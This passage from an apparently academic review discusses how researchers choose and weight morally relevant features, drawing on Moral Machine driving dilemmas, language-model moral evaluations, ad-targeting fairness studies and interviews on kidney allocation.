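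This would be compatible with how Noothigattu and colleagues intend their system to be used, which is only after all technical means of avoiding the dilemma, and any legal constraints that might settle it, have failed. They also say that the most important next step is to add ethical or legal principles. They recognise that the list of features is also too coarse, since it contains no probabilities or degrees of harm, but removing features can't fix that.

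### Finding structure that the first models missed

A plain weighted sum may also miss patterns in how people combine the features they were shown. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) presents a method for looking for such patterns and applies it to a subset of the Moral Machine data.

Many of the largest gaps between a simple model's predictions and people's answers are noise, which limits the obvious approach of looking for the scenarios with the largest gaps. If people spare a group 70% of the time and only one person has judged the scenario, the recorded rate will be 0% or 100%, so even a perfect prediction will be off by at least 30 percentage points. This happens often in the Moral Machine data. Scenarios about the number of victims make up about 21 million of the 25.6 million possible scenarios but only two of the 13 questions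 in a session, so they average about 0.3 answers each.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with a neural network trained on the same data. A network can learn complicated combinations of features and, with enough data, smooth out noise by learning from similar scenarios. The researchers looked for cases where the two models disagreed most, worked out what the simple model was missing, and added an interpretable term for it. They then refitted the model and repeated the process. They used the network as a guide to what was predictable, but the final model was still one that people could read.

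They found that the simple model improved when it included principles about differences between the two groups, such as age or sex, as well as the value of each character. They also identified three more specific effects and confirmed them in separate tests. The first, the "age of responsibility", is that people hold illegal crossing against adults more than against children, an interaction that a plain weighted sum can't represent. The second, "criminal dehumanization", is that people's usual preference for humans over animals is weaker when the human is a criminal. The third concerns asymmetries in how people assign responsibility.

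This method can recover interactions, thresholds and other patterns among the features on the screen. It can't find a feature that the screens never showed, because the network has the same inputs as the simple model. It also can't separate a feature from what visitors assumed about it, such as that an executive supports a family.

Once the two models agree, the researchers have good evidence that the simple model captures most of what can be predicted from this list of features, but not that the list is complete.

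### The list in later research

Later researchers had to choose again which of the nine factors to use and what to count as a good answer. Tang and colleagues built a method for testing the moral behaviour of driving software in a simulator. They drew on the Moral Machine, the German rules and two theories of human values to set four principles: treat individuals equally, put human life before animal life, minimise casualties, and consider whether people are obeying traffic rules.

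Tang and colleagues use a form of metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes part of a scenario and checks whether the output changes as it should. This helps when nobody can specify a single correct output. For example, if two scenarios differ only in a pedestrian's age or gender, the car should follow the same path in both. If it doesn't, the researchers record a moral violation.

The researchers therefore followed the German commission on age rather than the website's visitors. A car that saved the young as often as the visitors wanted would fail the test. The researchers describe their principles as widely recognised and common-sense, but the conflict over age shows that researchers have to choose between sources before writing such a test.

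In one simulation, Tang and colleagues set a car travelling at about 100 km/h towards a woman, with a girl in the next lane. The software was more likely to hit the girl than the woman. In another simulation, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. These results don't establish that the software valued the woman over the girl or the boar over the pedestrian. Tang and colleagues cite research in which perception systems failed to detect children about 20% more often than adults, so the software may not have detected the girl. They suggest further analysis to find which part of the system is responsible.

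Researchers who test language models have often used the Moral Machine results as the standard to match. bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios each and had them choose between two cases in every scenario. They estimated the nine effects for each model and measured their overall distance from the human effects. Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close, though many exaggerated particular preferences. GPT-4's effects for sparing humans and for sparing more lives were both above 0.9.

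These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but it still matters what counts as a good score. Later versions of GPT-3.5 were nearly neutral about age, which bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe as a persistent deviation from human preferences. The same neutrality would be a success under the principle of equal treatment that Tang and colleagues use. A model can move closer to the human results by discriminating more by age, and a reader who sees only the overall distance would not know why it had moved closer.

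Research on collective choice has also used these features. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should accept when its members disagree. In one experiment, the voters are 137 countries. Following Kim and colleagues, they fitted 24 feature weights to each country's Moral Machine answers. They then generated 100 random policies, each a list of 24 numbers between −1 and 1, and used each country's weights to work out which policies it would approve.

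Dong and colleagues ran 60 such elections to compare rules for collective consent. One rule lets groups of voters block options they strongly dislike, in proportion to the group's size. In all 60 elections, it accepted at least one policy that fewer than half of the countries approved. Another version, which makes an option easier to block when fewer voters approve it, avoided this problem.

The experiment is a reasonable test of the voting rules, as the researchers intended, but the original list of features restricts the policies as well as the voters. A policy ignores a feature completely only if it gives that feature a weight of exactly zero, and the chance of drawing exactly zero from a continuous range is zero. The countries could therefore approve policies that gave age very little weight, but none of the candidates followed the German rule.

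## Targeted advertising: researchers' factors and users' own complaints

Almost everyone who uses the internet has seen a targeted ad, whereas few people have had to decide whom a car should hit. Researchers can therefore ask people what has bothered them about real ads, or they can write scenarios and have people judge them, as in the studies of self-driving cars. The two methods have produced quite different lists of morally relevant features.

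The researchers wanted their results to inform policy, marketing or later research, not to train an AI system. But platforms use algorithms to decide who sees which ads, and a developer who wanted such an algorithm to respect people's moral views would also need a list of morally relevant features.

### From the advertiser to the screen

*Increasing Fairness in Targeted Advertising*, a set of guidelines for platforms and advertisers, divides the process into targeting, delivery and display.

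In targeting, the advertiser tells the platform who may see the ad. *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (Speicher, Ali and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways to do this on Facebook. Advertisers can pick attributes, such as men aged 35 who are interested in tennis. They can upload a list of people's names, phone numbers or email addresses. Or they can ask Facebook to find people who resemble their existing customers.

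In delivery, the platform's algorithm selects who in that audience sees the ad, partly through auctions between advertisers. In display, the ad appears on the user's screen, where a colleague might also see it.

Each step suggests different features for a study. Targeting suggests the attributes an advertiser chose and why. Delivery suggests the advertiser's budget and who saw the ad. Display suggests what the ad shows, how often it repeats and who else can see the screen.

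### A job ad that some groups see more often

In *Exploring User Perceptions of Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, Plane, Redmiles and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 2,100 people to help policymakers and advertisers understand what concerns users. Plane's master's thesis, *Reactions Regarding Online Discrimination and Ad Profiles* (2017), describes how the team arrived at its factors.

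In a first pilot, 988 people each read one scenario in which one group saw an ad more often than others did. The researchers combined eight groups, defined by characteristics such as race, political affiliation or health, with eight explanations for the difference. They took some of the explanations from Datta and colleagues, who had found that an ad for a highly paid executive job appeared nearly six times as often for men as for women.

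Before the pilot, eight people tried the survey while thinking aloud. Several doubted that the events described could happen, so the researchers made the scenarios read more like stories and added a question about believability. Participants influenced the wording, but the researchers chose the factors.

After the pilot, the researchers cut the list to race alone. The scenarios about race had divided people most, and the researchers hoped that stronger reactions would make the explanations easier to compare. That makes sense for studying the explanations, but the main survey can't show how people would weigh race against health or political views.

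In the main survey, a local technology firm hires an ad network, a company that places ads on other websites, to advertise a job on a local news site. The researchers varied four factors:

- whether Asian, black or white people saw the ad more often
- whether the targeting used race or browsing behaviour
- whether a human or an algorithm made the decision
- whether the decision was made at the firm or the ad network

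A second pilot with 192 people helped the team choose a statistical model, and 924 people then took the main survey. The median rating was "moderate problem" when the targeting used race and "minor problem" when it used browsing behaviour. In the fitted model, the odds of a more serious rating were 0.48 times as high for browsing-based targeting as for race-based targeting. Relative to ads that white people saw more often, the odds were 0.58 times as high for ads that black people saw more often and 0.55 times as high for ads that Asian people saw more often. The ratings did not differ significantly between human and algorithmic decisions, or between companies.

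A developer could turn these results into feature weights by taking their logarithms. Browsing-based targeting would get a weight of about −0.7 on seriousness, and favouring black people about −0.5. But these weights are averages across respondents, and the odds of a more serious rating were 2.4 times as high for black respondents as for white ones. The people most exposed to this kind of discrimination would therefore have rated many campaigns more harshly than a system using these weights.

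The developer would also have to decide which answers to train on. While 17% of respondents said the advertiser was "not at all responsible" for the outcome, 49% agreed that it had behaved ethically. Apparently, people can consider an outcome a problem and hold a company partly responsible for it without calling the company unethical.

It is also hard to say what people liked about browsing-based targeting. In one such scenario, Asian people saw the ad more often because they visited technology job sites more often. Nobody had selected them by race, they could control which sites they visited, and a visit to a job site is a good sign that someone wants a job. The survey varied these three features together, so its results can't show which of them mattered. Answers to an open question might have helped, but Plane comments only on how thoughtful they were.

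### When does demographic targeting seem unfair?

Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia (2025) propose in *Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting* that people see targeting as discriminatory when the attribute has little to do with what customers want or when people can't control it. They also expect people to object more if the company seems to be discriminating on purpose. The researchers adapted the ideas of relevance and control from work on hiring decisions, so their factors also came from the literature.

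In one experiment, 1,388 people read about a company's plan for advertising a new product and rated the plan's fairness from 1 to 9.

| Who would see the ad | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| People of a particular race | 3.71 |
| People of a particular socioeconomic status | 4.64 |
| People of a particular gender | 4.92 |
| People in a particular region | 5.12 |
| People in a particular age group | 5.17 |
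| People who had bought similar products | 5.80 |
| The general public | 5.88 |

Participants in a separate test rated race as the least relevant and least controllable of the six targeting criteria, and behaviour as the most relevant and controllable. Their fairness ratings for targeting by past purchases did not differ significantly from those for advertising to everyone. This fits Plane and colleagues' finding that people reacted more mildly to targeting based on browsing.

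The objection can also affect what people choose. Some participants learned that they were seeing a McDonald's ad because of their gender, age or race, and others learned that they were seeing it as members of the general public. When offered a chance to win either a $100 McDonald's gift card or a $50 Amazon card, 24.4% of the first group chose McDonald's, compared with 31.3% of the second.

Relevance made a large difference. When a company said that women preferred the taste and texture of its new snacks, participants rated advertising them directly to women as less fair than advertising them to everyone (6.41 versus 7.39). When it said that the snacks suited women's nutritional needs, participants rated advertising to women as slightly fairer (6.97 versus 6.59). A developer who gave "uses gender" one fixed weight would get at least one of these cases wrong. The feature list needs to include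 the product, or the reason it suits one group, and the model needs a term that combines that feature with gender.

Participants in the experiment on targeting criteria also wrote up to five thoughts explaining their ratings. Shaddy and colleagues had 696 other people judge how strongly each thought expressed the idea of discrimination, using the researchers' definition. Fairness ratings were lower where the thoughts expressed discrimination more strongly, as the theory predicts. The correlation was −0.53, so these judgments account for about 28% of the variation in the fairness ratings. Some of the rest is surely noise, but participants may also have written about privacy, convenience or wasted money. The coding doesn't distinguish those topics, so it was a good test of whether discrimination matters but couldn't identify what else does.

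### What the industry might leave out

Shaddy and colleagues also surveyed 164 full-time MBA students at UCLA's business school, whom they describe as current and future managers. The students did not consider demographic targeting less fair than broad advertising. If working marketers share this view, a company that wrote its own list of morally relevant features might leave out the basis of its targeting.

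These were students at a single school, so they are weak evidence about the whole industry. Sample size is less of a worry, because if half the students had judged each strategy, a gap as large as the one consumers showed in a similar experiment with a hard seltzer ad would have been statistically significant almost 90% of the time. The students were also giving their own opinion, and a manager who thinks targeting is fair may still know that customers dislike it and list it as a business risk.

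The gap may also have more to do with knowledge than with values. In another experiment, people rated targeting by gender as fairer when they learned that it was standard practice, which MBA students presumably know already. Consumers might become more accepting as they learn how marketing works. But a practice doesn't become fair because it is common, so the better-informed group isn't obviously the better judge.

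Written guidelines had a similar gap. Plane compared recommendations from the US Federal Trade Commission, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and industry bodies such as the American Advertising Federation. Only the Electronic Frontier Foundation's document mentioned discrimination, the main concern of both surveys, as a possible consequence of behavioural advertising.

Speicher and colleagues recount that Facebook let advertisers include or exclude people by "ethnic affinity", its estimate of their interest in content about an ethnic community. After press criticism and a civil rights lawsuit, Facebook eventually agreed to stop advertisers from using this attribute in ads for housing, employment and financial services.

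The rule covers race in job ads, which also mattered to survey participants, but it leaves out some of what they objected to. Participants gave race the lowest fairness score even when they knew nothing about the product, but the rule applied to only three kinds of ads. It also didn't mention socioeconomic status, which had the second-lowest score. In 2019, Facebook went further and disabled demographic targeting for housing, credit and job ads after settling several lawsuits, the Warsaw Business Journal reported.

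US law restricts discrimination in these areas, so it makes sense that the platform began there. But a list that grows in response to lawsuits will mostly contain things people can sue over. A developer who took features from it would learn what had become a legal problem, which may be only a small part of what people consider wrong.

### Asking people what bothered them

Wu, Bice and colleagues (2023), in *The Slow Violence of Surveillance Capitalism*, asked people about their experiences of behavioural advertising, which uses records of someone's online activity to choose ads for them. The researchers screened 1,275 people in the US and surveyed the 420 who said they had recently felt violated by such an ad. Of these, 315 described what had happened.

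One researcher read the accounts and labelled what each person described, revising the labels along the way. A second researcher then applied the labels independently. The whole team discussed the results and grouped them into four harms, which can overlap:

- **Psychological distress** includes unease, irritation and suspicion. About a fifth of the accounts mentioned discomfort with how specific the ads were. Others complained of seeing the same ad over and over.
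- **Loss of autonomy** covers a lack of consent and a loss of control over what other people learn. One woman had shopped for honeymoon lingerie at home, then saw lingerie ads on her work computer with a coworker beside her.
- **Constriction of behaviour** means that people change how they use technology to avoid the ads. One participant stopped booking therapy appointments online after seeing ads about depression and PTSD.
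- **Algorithmic marginalisation and traumatisation** concerns ads that draw attention to someone's identity or vulnerability. A person who had searched for a grandmother's headstone said that ads brought back the loss several times a day.

The categories came partly from the researchers, who interpreted participants' accounts of their experiences as harms and drew on earlier work about privacy and advertising. The woman at the office described being mortified, and the researchers classed this as a loss of autonomy. Another team might have classed it as social embarrassment and built a different feature.

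Plane had also used an open method in a separate study for the same thesis. She interviewed 15 people while they looked at the lists of interests that Google and Facebook had inferred about them. Of these participants, 64% said wrong guesses were more uncomfortable than right ones. Her survey on job ads, however, had no factor for accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' study, endless flooring ads similarly annoyed a participant who had researched flooring for their mother. But accurate targeting can also hurt people. Another participant, who had once abused opiates, was upset that Facebook had selected them for ads about treatment.

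A developer could build features from these accounts, such as whether the person has already bought the product, whether someone else can see the screen, and whether the ad concerns a recent death or illness. The main experiments by Plane and colleagues and by Shaddy and colleagues included none of these features. They focused on how a company chose its audience, while people describing their own experiences talked mostly about what happened after the ad reached them.

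### What users cannot see

Some of this difference comes from the questions. Wu and colleagues asked for a privacy-violating experience and so received complaints about privacy, while Plane and colleagues wrote scenarios about discrimination. It would be fairer to ask similar people an open question about advertising in general and count how many of the researchers' factors they mention.

But even a neutral question would miss some harms, because a woman who is never shown an ad for an executive job doesn't know to complain about it. Some of Wu and colleagues' participants felt discriminated against, but by ads they had seen, such as ads about menopause that drew attention to their age. Researchers can detect differences in who sees an ad by comparing many users, and they can describe those differences to participants in a written scenario. This is a good reason to let experts add features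 to a list, even when users supply most of it.

Users can also misinterpret what they see. Several participants suspected their phones of listening to private conversations, a belief that Wu and colleagues say journalists and researchers have often debunked. A developer who took this complaint literally would add a feature for something that doesn't happen. It would be more useful to record that people were upset by seeing an ad about something they thought they had discussed in private.

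The accounts also do not provide weights for the harms. The researchers surveyed only people who had felt violated, about a third of those screened, and did not ask them to compare the harms. They suggest measuring the four harms as a next step.

### Discrimination without a sensitive attribute

Even if a developer combined all these lists into one covering every attribute that anyone considered sensitive, an advertiser could still reach almost the same audience through attributes that look harmless. Speicher and colleagues showed how easy this was on Facebook, which tracked more than 1,100 standard attributes for US users and hundreds of thousands of more specific interests.

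They measured each attribute with what they call a representation ratio:

representation ratio = share of relevant people in the group whom the advertiser targets / share of relevant people outside the group whom the advertiser targets

Relevant people are those who would find the ad useful. If an employer targets 10% of the relevant women and 20% of the relevant men, the ratio for women is 0.5, where 1 means equal treatment. The researchers suggest treating a campaign as discriminatory when it is more than 1.25 times as likely to target one group as the other, a threshold borrowed from a common US test for discrimination.

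Using voter records from North Carolina, they calculated these ratios for black users. The ratio was 7.06 for "African American affinity", 6.44 for "very liberal", and 4.91 for an interest in online games. Facebook's rule removed the first attribute for some ads, but "very liberal" was nearly as selective. An employer who excluded people interested in online games would exclude black users at almost five times the rate of others, and most people would not think to put that interest on a list of restricted attributes.

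Advertisers could also target a racial group without selecting any attributes, by uploading a contact list. The researchers uploaded contact details for 10,000 randomly selected black voters without telling Facebook their race. Facebook matched about 6,300 of them to active users and estimated that 82.5% of those were in its African American affinity group. The researchers did not show anyone an ad, so the test shows that advertisers could use this method but doesn't measure how many did.

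For this reason, Speicher and colleagues argue that discrimination should be judged by who is in the audience, not by which attributes were used to select it. The public only partly agrees. In every scenario in the survey by Plane and colleagues, one racial group saw the job ad more often, but people minded less when browsing behaviour was the cause.

A developer could respect that view and still get the online gaming case wrong. People judged a case in which visits to job sites affected who saw a job ad, which seems both innocent and relevant, but not one in which an employer used an unrelated hobby as a stand-in for race. A model with one feature for "race or browsing" would give both cases the same lenient score. To tell them apart, it would need features for the make-up of the audience, the relevance of the behaviour and perhaps the advertiser's intent.

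Measuring the audience still requires someone to choose features, by deciding which groups to compare and who counts as relevant. Speicher and colleagues point out that an audience of mostly men may be fine for an ad for men's clothes but highly discriminatory for an ad for a well-paid job.

### When the platform narrows the audience

An employer can avoid all these attributes and still reach an unequal audience, because the platform also selects who sees the ad during delivery. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) explains how a small budget alone could cause this.

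In a hypothetical case, an employer bids 5 cents to show a job ad to any adult in a city. Other advertisers bid 4 cents to reach men and 6 cents to reach women. The employer wins the auctions for men and loses those for women, so only men see the ad. A bid of 7 cents would have reached both. The employer did not intend to exclude women, and a list of the targeting attributes would show nothing wrong.

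The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over its delivery algorithm in 2019, and Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the algorithm discriminated. The research team published its tests a week after the lawsuit. *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) reports that the team found white users more often saw ads for houses for sale and minority users more often saw ads for houses to rent.

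Removing demographic targeting didn't solve this. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) presents a method for testing whether platforms skew delivery when advertisers haven't asked them to. The Warsaw Business Journal reported that, in tests with pairs of similar jobs, Facebook showed an ad for Domino's drivers to more men and one for Instacart drivers to more women, matching the existing workforces, though neither ad specified a gender. Ads for software jobs at Nvidia and Netflix showed the same pattern, as did ads for sales jobs in cars and jewellery. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later told Global Witness, the campaign group that published *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, that it does not allow advertisers to target such ads by gender. Even under that rule, the algorithm can still send one ad mostly to men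 and the other mostly to women.

People might well judge these cases differently. Someone could excuse an employer who couldn't afford to reach women but blame a platform that kept showing men the jobs men already hold. In the main survey by Plane and colleagues, the unequal audience always came from race or browsing behaviour, so a developer can't use its weights to decide how to treat an imbalance that comes from an auction. A study meant to guide a delivery algorithm would have to tell participants which people saw the ad and what caused the difference, even if the advertiser had selected no targeting options.

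## Studies that ask people to name what matters

Wu and colleagues collected people's complaints about advertising but did not turn them into weighted features. Researchers who study kidney allocation have turned what people say matters into weighted features. Freedman and colleagues, for example, built their three patient features from attributes people had named.

A list of attributes doesn't show why people named them. Someone who writes "age" may think that young patients gain more years from a kidney, that old patients cope worse with surgery, or that old people have already had their share of life. Interviewers can ask for the reason, and a developer who knew it might build a different feature, such as years of life gained or the risk of the operation.

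### Twenty interviews about kidneys

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers interviewed 20 people in the United States between January and July 2024. They recruited members of the public through the online platform Prolific, regardless of experience with kidney disease. The interviewer explained transplants and dialysis, then asked each participant to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys and was not bound by existing ones.

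The questions became less open as the interview went on:

1. The interviewer asked which features of a patient should count, which should not, and why.
2. The interviewer then asked about any of nine prepared features that the participant had not mentioned. These were age, years of life gained, dependents, past behaviour such as drinking or smoking, criminal record, obesity, years on the waiting list, unrelated illnesses, and weekly work hours after the transplant.
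3. The participant compared two patients who differed in only two features, both of which the participant had called relevant. For example, one patient might have three dependents and have waited one year, while the other had no dependents and had waited seven.
4. The participant judged two more comparisons, the same for everyone, with six features that the researchers had chosen.

The open questions came first, so the prepared list could not influence the answers to them. For the last step, though, the researchers chose the features. They included weekly work hours, which people in earlier research had given little or no weight, to check whether the new interviews agreed with past findings. Most participants did dismiss work hours.

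In the last two comparisons, the researchers replaced age, which almost everyone had named early and without prompting, with years of life gained. This suits the eight participants who used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. But anyone who thinks dependents matter mainly when the patient is young, a view that came up in the interviews, could no longer tell which patient was young.

### What people named, and why they disagreed

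Almost all participants volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. They disagreed about much of the rest.

| Feature | Why some would count it | Why others would not, or only with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Younger patients have more years to gain | Everyone deserves to be kept alive |
| Dependents | A transplant helps more people | It is unfair to people without children |
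| Drinking and smoking | They predict how the patient will treat the new kidney, or show responsibility for the illness | They are in the past, and the patient may have had treatment |
| Criminal record | Serious violent crimes should lower a patient's priority | It has no medical relevance, and existing biases could make its use discriminatory |
| Obesity | It affects surgery and recovery | It may come from poverty or genetics |
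| Work hours | They may indicate quality of life | They tie a kidney to productivity |

People who agreed that a feature should count could still disagree about why it mattered. Most participants would consider time on the waiting list, but some saw it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and some as a matter of fairness to those who had queued longest. If one patient has waited one year and another three, someone who cares about the queue will favour the second, while someone who cares about urgency may not yet favour either.

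Four participants counted waiting time only when it fell between about five and ten years. They had heard in the introduction that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average. A real committee would want this information, but it means the threshold came partly from the interviewer's script. If the interviewer had described the yearly risk of death instead, participants might have given a different rule.

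Participants also had two reasons for caring about past drinking. Some asked whether the patient would take care of the kidney, while others held the patient responsible for the illness. These reasons conflict for a patient who drank heavily but stopped ten years ago. A feature that records only drinks per day before diagnosis can't distinguish between the two reasons, so its weight would mix a prediction with a judgment of blame.

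The researchers grouped participants' reasons into six values: how much the patient gains, how urgent the need is, how many people benefit, whether the patient will act responsibly, whether they acted irresponsibly in the past, and fairness. They note that the first four fit easily into a model that adds up expected benefits, while past irresponsibility and fairness fit less well. For some participants, fairness limited how a feature could be used. Three participants suggested giving contested features little or no weight, or using them only to break ties.

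### How people combined what they had named

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One considered whether someone had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent seemed enormous whether it happened to one child or two. The same participant thought a two-year difference in waiting time was too small to matter and decided by years of life gained.

In difficult comparisons, eight participants settled on a single prominent feature, often after dismissing others, and four gave each patient points. One participant normally looked at life expectancy first and considered dependents only if the patients had similar life expectancies. A weighted sum can approximate this rule by giving life expectancy a very large weight, but it can't reproduce the point at which the participant starts considering dependents.

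The researchers then described five strategies, including going with one's gut, following if-then rules, and giving each feature a weight and adding the weights up. Most participants said the last fitted them best. This seems to support the linear choice model, although participants could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, and the researchers concluded that these self-descriptions were not very useful.

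The reasons people gave for particular choices were more informative, though not always accurate. One participant said they gave waiting time more weight in one of the two fixed comparisons because the patients' life expectancies were closer than in the other, but the gap was ten years in that comparison and five in the other. Developers should check such explanations against people's choices before building features from them.

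Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said that more information might change their decision. The researchers had picked the two fixed comparisons because people in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* had often changed their answers to them, so this count doesn't show how often people are unsure about ordinary cases. In the interviews, 14 of 20 participants chose the same patient in one comparison, and 12 did in the other.

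Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant as they talked about it. Two of them did so about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A survey that only collected a list of features would have recorded their first answers.

### What people say about driving

Researchers have also asked people what a self-driving car should consider, but their questions have differed in how much they left open.

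*Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) used a mixed design to test whether the way a scene is shown affects what people find relevant. The researchers showed black-and-white schematic drawings of traffic scenes to 103 people and 3D animations of the same scenes to another 101, mostly university students. In one dangerous scene, an empty car with failed brakes approaches a crossing where one of two pedestrians is a small child. In a low-risk scene, the car must choose its position on a narrow road with pedestrians on both sides, one of them in a wheelchair.

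The researchers supplied ten considerations taken from moral psychology and medical ethics: physical harm, psychological harm, vulnerability, social utility, the pedestrian's moral responsibility, legality, delay, damage to the car, choosing by lottery, and "fair innings", the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain number of years of life. For every scene, participants rated the relevance of each consideration from 1 to 5 and could add their own.

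Both groups rated physical harm highest in the dangerous scenes, with averages of 4.63 for the animations and 4.54 for the drawings. They differed most clearly on damage to the car in low-risk scenes, which averaged about 3.1 for the animations and 3.8 for the drawings. The animation group also rated the pedestrian's responsibility higher in dangerous scenes, at 3.55 compared with 3.12.

Gros and colleagues conclude that animations make people more utilitarian, by which they mainly mean concerned with minimising harm. The lower rating for the car fits this, but the higher rating for responsibility fits less well, since someone who only wanted to minimise harm would not care whose fault the danger was. They also studied the two groups about a year apart, and 32 people in the animation group had a master's degree, compared with 15 in the other. They acknowledge that the formats differed in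 colour, detail and movement, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

The format made no visible difference to how many people thought of something new. In each group, eight people (about 8%) proposed a new consideration that the researchers judged relevant, and both groups suggested sustainability and damage to the surroundings. Gros and colleagues still argue that the animations helped, because the eight were a larger share of the people who had called the list incomplete (36 in the animation group, compared with 51 in the other). By the end, participants had rated the same ten considerations about 21 times on average, which may have made it hard to think of others.

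In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) began by asking 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects it should take into account. They sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. Some, such as safety and traffic law, were familiar from crash dilemmas. Others included emissions, passengers' comfort, local customs, courtesy, communication with pedestrians, and giving the driver enough warning before handing back control.

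The experts then watched a video of a car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibited overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. The researchers asked what would happen next and why, and some experts volunteered what the car should do. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should overtake, even if this broke a rule.

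This case has little in common with a typical crash dilemma, such as those on the Moral Machine website:

| | Crash dilemma | Overtaking the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Which people die | Small risks, delay, comfort and emissions |
| The law | Whether pedestrians are crossing legally | Whether the car may cross a solid line |
| The people | Their age, gender, fitness and status | Whether they are cycling, riding in the car or driving behind it |
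| The options | Stay on course or swerve | Follow, overtake or let the driver take over |

None of the 13 categories treats age, gender or social status as a reason to favour one person over another. When the experts talked about fairness, they meant, for example, that a car should give pedestrians and passengers equal consideration, or that safety features should not be reserved for people who can afford them. They might still consider age in a crash, because people name what a question brings to mind, and Suryana and colleagues asked about planning a manoeuvre rather than choosing a victim.

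The cyclist case also shows why a named consideration isn't yet a usable feature. Experts gave safety as a reason for both options. Some worried that the car might cause a collision by overtaking, while others thought that staying behind would disrupt traffic and create other risks. If a developer recorded only "safety", the feature would not consistently favor either option. The developer would need to describe each risk separately, such as the chance of meeting an oncoming car.

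### From an answer to a feature

Between a participant's sentence and a column in a table, researchers have to make several choices.

Researchers first decide what the person meant. In the kidney interviews, two researchers independently labelled the transcripts. Some labels described what the participant had said, and others interpreted it. For example, one participant wanted to put a slightly higher value on a life that was "supporting other lives". A descriptive label might be "dependents count", while an interpretive one might be "count everyone who benefits". The descriptive label leads to a feature for the number of dependents, but the interpretive one could also lead to priority for a nurse or a teacher.

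Suryana and colleagues also inferred reasons that the experts had not stated. They assigned each reason to one or more of four levels, from moral principles down to steering and braking. They took these levels from the theory of meaningful human control, which holds that an automated system should respond to the relevant human reasons. Because the four levels guided their coding, only the 13 categories can have emerged from the interviews, although they later say that both the categories and the levels did.

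Researchers must next decide which answers to merge. Suppose a team keeps every feature that at least ten people mention. If six people say "young children" and five say "elderly parents", the team drops both features, but it would keep a combined feature called "dependents", which has 11 mentions. The team can therefore keep or drop a feature by changing how broadly it defines the category, without breaking its own rule.

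The kidney studies defined dependents in different ways. In the interviews, the prepared list described them as "young children or elderly parents". The first study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* used child dependents, and the second used elderly dependents. Some interview participants thought that dependents mattered only if they were young, so a developer could learn little from these people's weight for elderly dependents about how they would prioritize a patient with a toddler.

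Merging also affects how many new ideas a study appears to find. Gros and colleagues counted eight people in each group who proposed something relevant and new, and another 17 in the animation group and 16 in the other who suggested variations on the existing considerations. Another team might have counted some of these variations as new.

Researchers then decide which rare answers to drop. Freedman and colleagues discarded dependents as a feature, although more people wanted to include them than exclude them. Suryana and colleagues kept five categories that each came from a single expert, including environmental responsibility. Requiring two experts per category would have cut their list from 13 to eight. Both choices suited the studies' purposes, since Freedman and colleagues needed a list short enough to test every pair of patients and Suryana and colleagues wanted a broad map of possible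 reasons. But a developer who reuses either list also accepts that study's decision about which answers were too rare to include.

Finally, someone has to choose each feature's levels and wording. A participant who says that drinking matters hasn't said whether to compare one drink a month with five a day, or to ask whether the patient has stopped. Interviews have an advantage over lists here. The person who treated dependents as a yes-or-no question in effect specified levels that a developer could use.

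Both interview teams had more than one person code the answers and settled disagreements by discussion. This catches careless readings, but colleagues who share a theory and a research aim may miss the same things. The kidney researchers acknowledge that their experience in building ethical AI tools influenced their questions and analysis. A stronger check would be to show participants the finished list and ask whether it still contained what they had meant.

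### Who was asked, and how many

Twenty people are enough to show that a model leaves something out, since one person who uses a threshold disproves the claim that everyone adds up weighted features. But twenty is too few to measure how common thresholds are. Even if the participants had been a random sample, finding that 10 of 20 used non-linear rules would be compatible with a true share of about 30% to 70%. For the four who changed their opinions, the range would be about 8% to 42%.

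A small sample can also miss a consideration. If 5% of the public would raise a particular point in an interview, the chance that none of 20 randomly chosen people raises it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 people, as in the survey by Freedman and colleagues, the chance falls below 1%. The kidney researchers stopped recruiting when they had enough material to compare people's reasoning with computational models. This was sensible for their question, but someone who wanted a complete list of features would have needed to continue until new interviews stopped adding features.

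The sample wasn't random either. Thirteen of the 20 participants were women, most leaned liberal, and the oldest who gave an age was 53. Nobody old enough to lose out under a typical age rule discussed age. The researchers also cite earlier work in which kidney specialists seemed to put health first and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers, so a panel of doctors might have produced a shorter list. Interviews run by language models could make larger samples cheaper, but they wouldn't by themselves correct the bias in who volunteers.

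### What people forget, and what a prompt suggests

Freedman and colleagues suspected that people would approve of features they hadn't thought to mention, and the kidney interviews support this. Three participants brought up lifestyle without prompting, and another eight called past drinking or smoking relevant once the interviewer asked. An open question alone would have missed those eight, and a team that dropped rare answers might have removed the feature.

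Reading out a list helps people remember, but it can also suggest an answer. Some of the eight may have already cared about drinking, while others may have agreed because the question made it sound important. Their stated reasons help a little in telling these apart, since someone who explains how drinking could damage the new kidney has at least thought about it.

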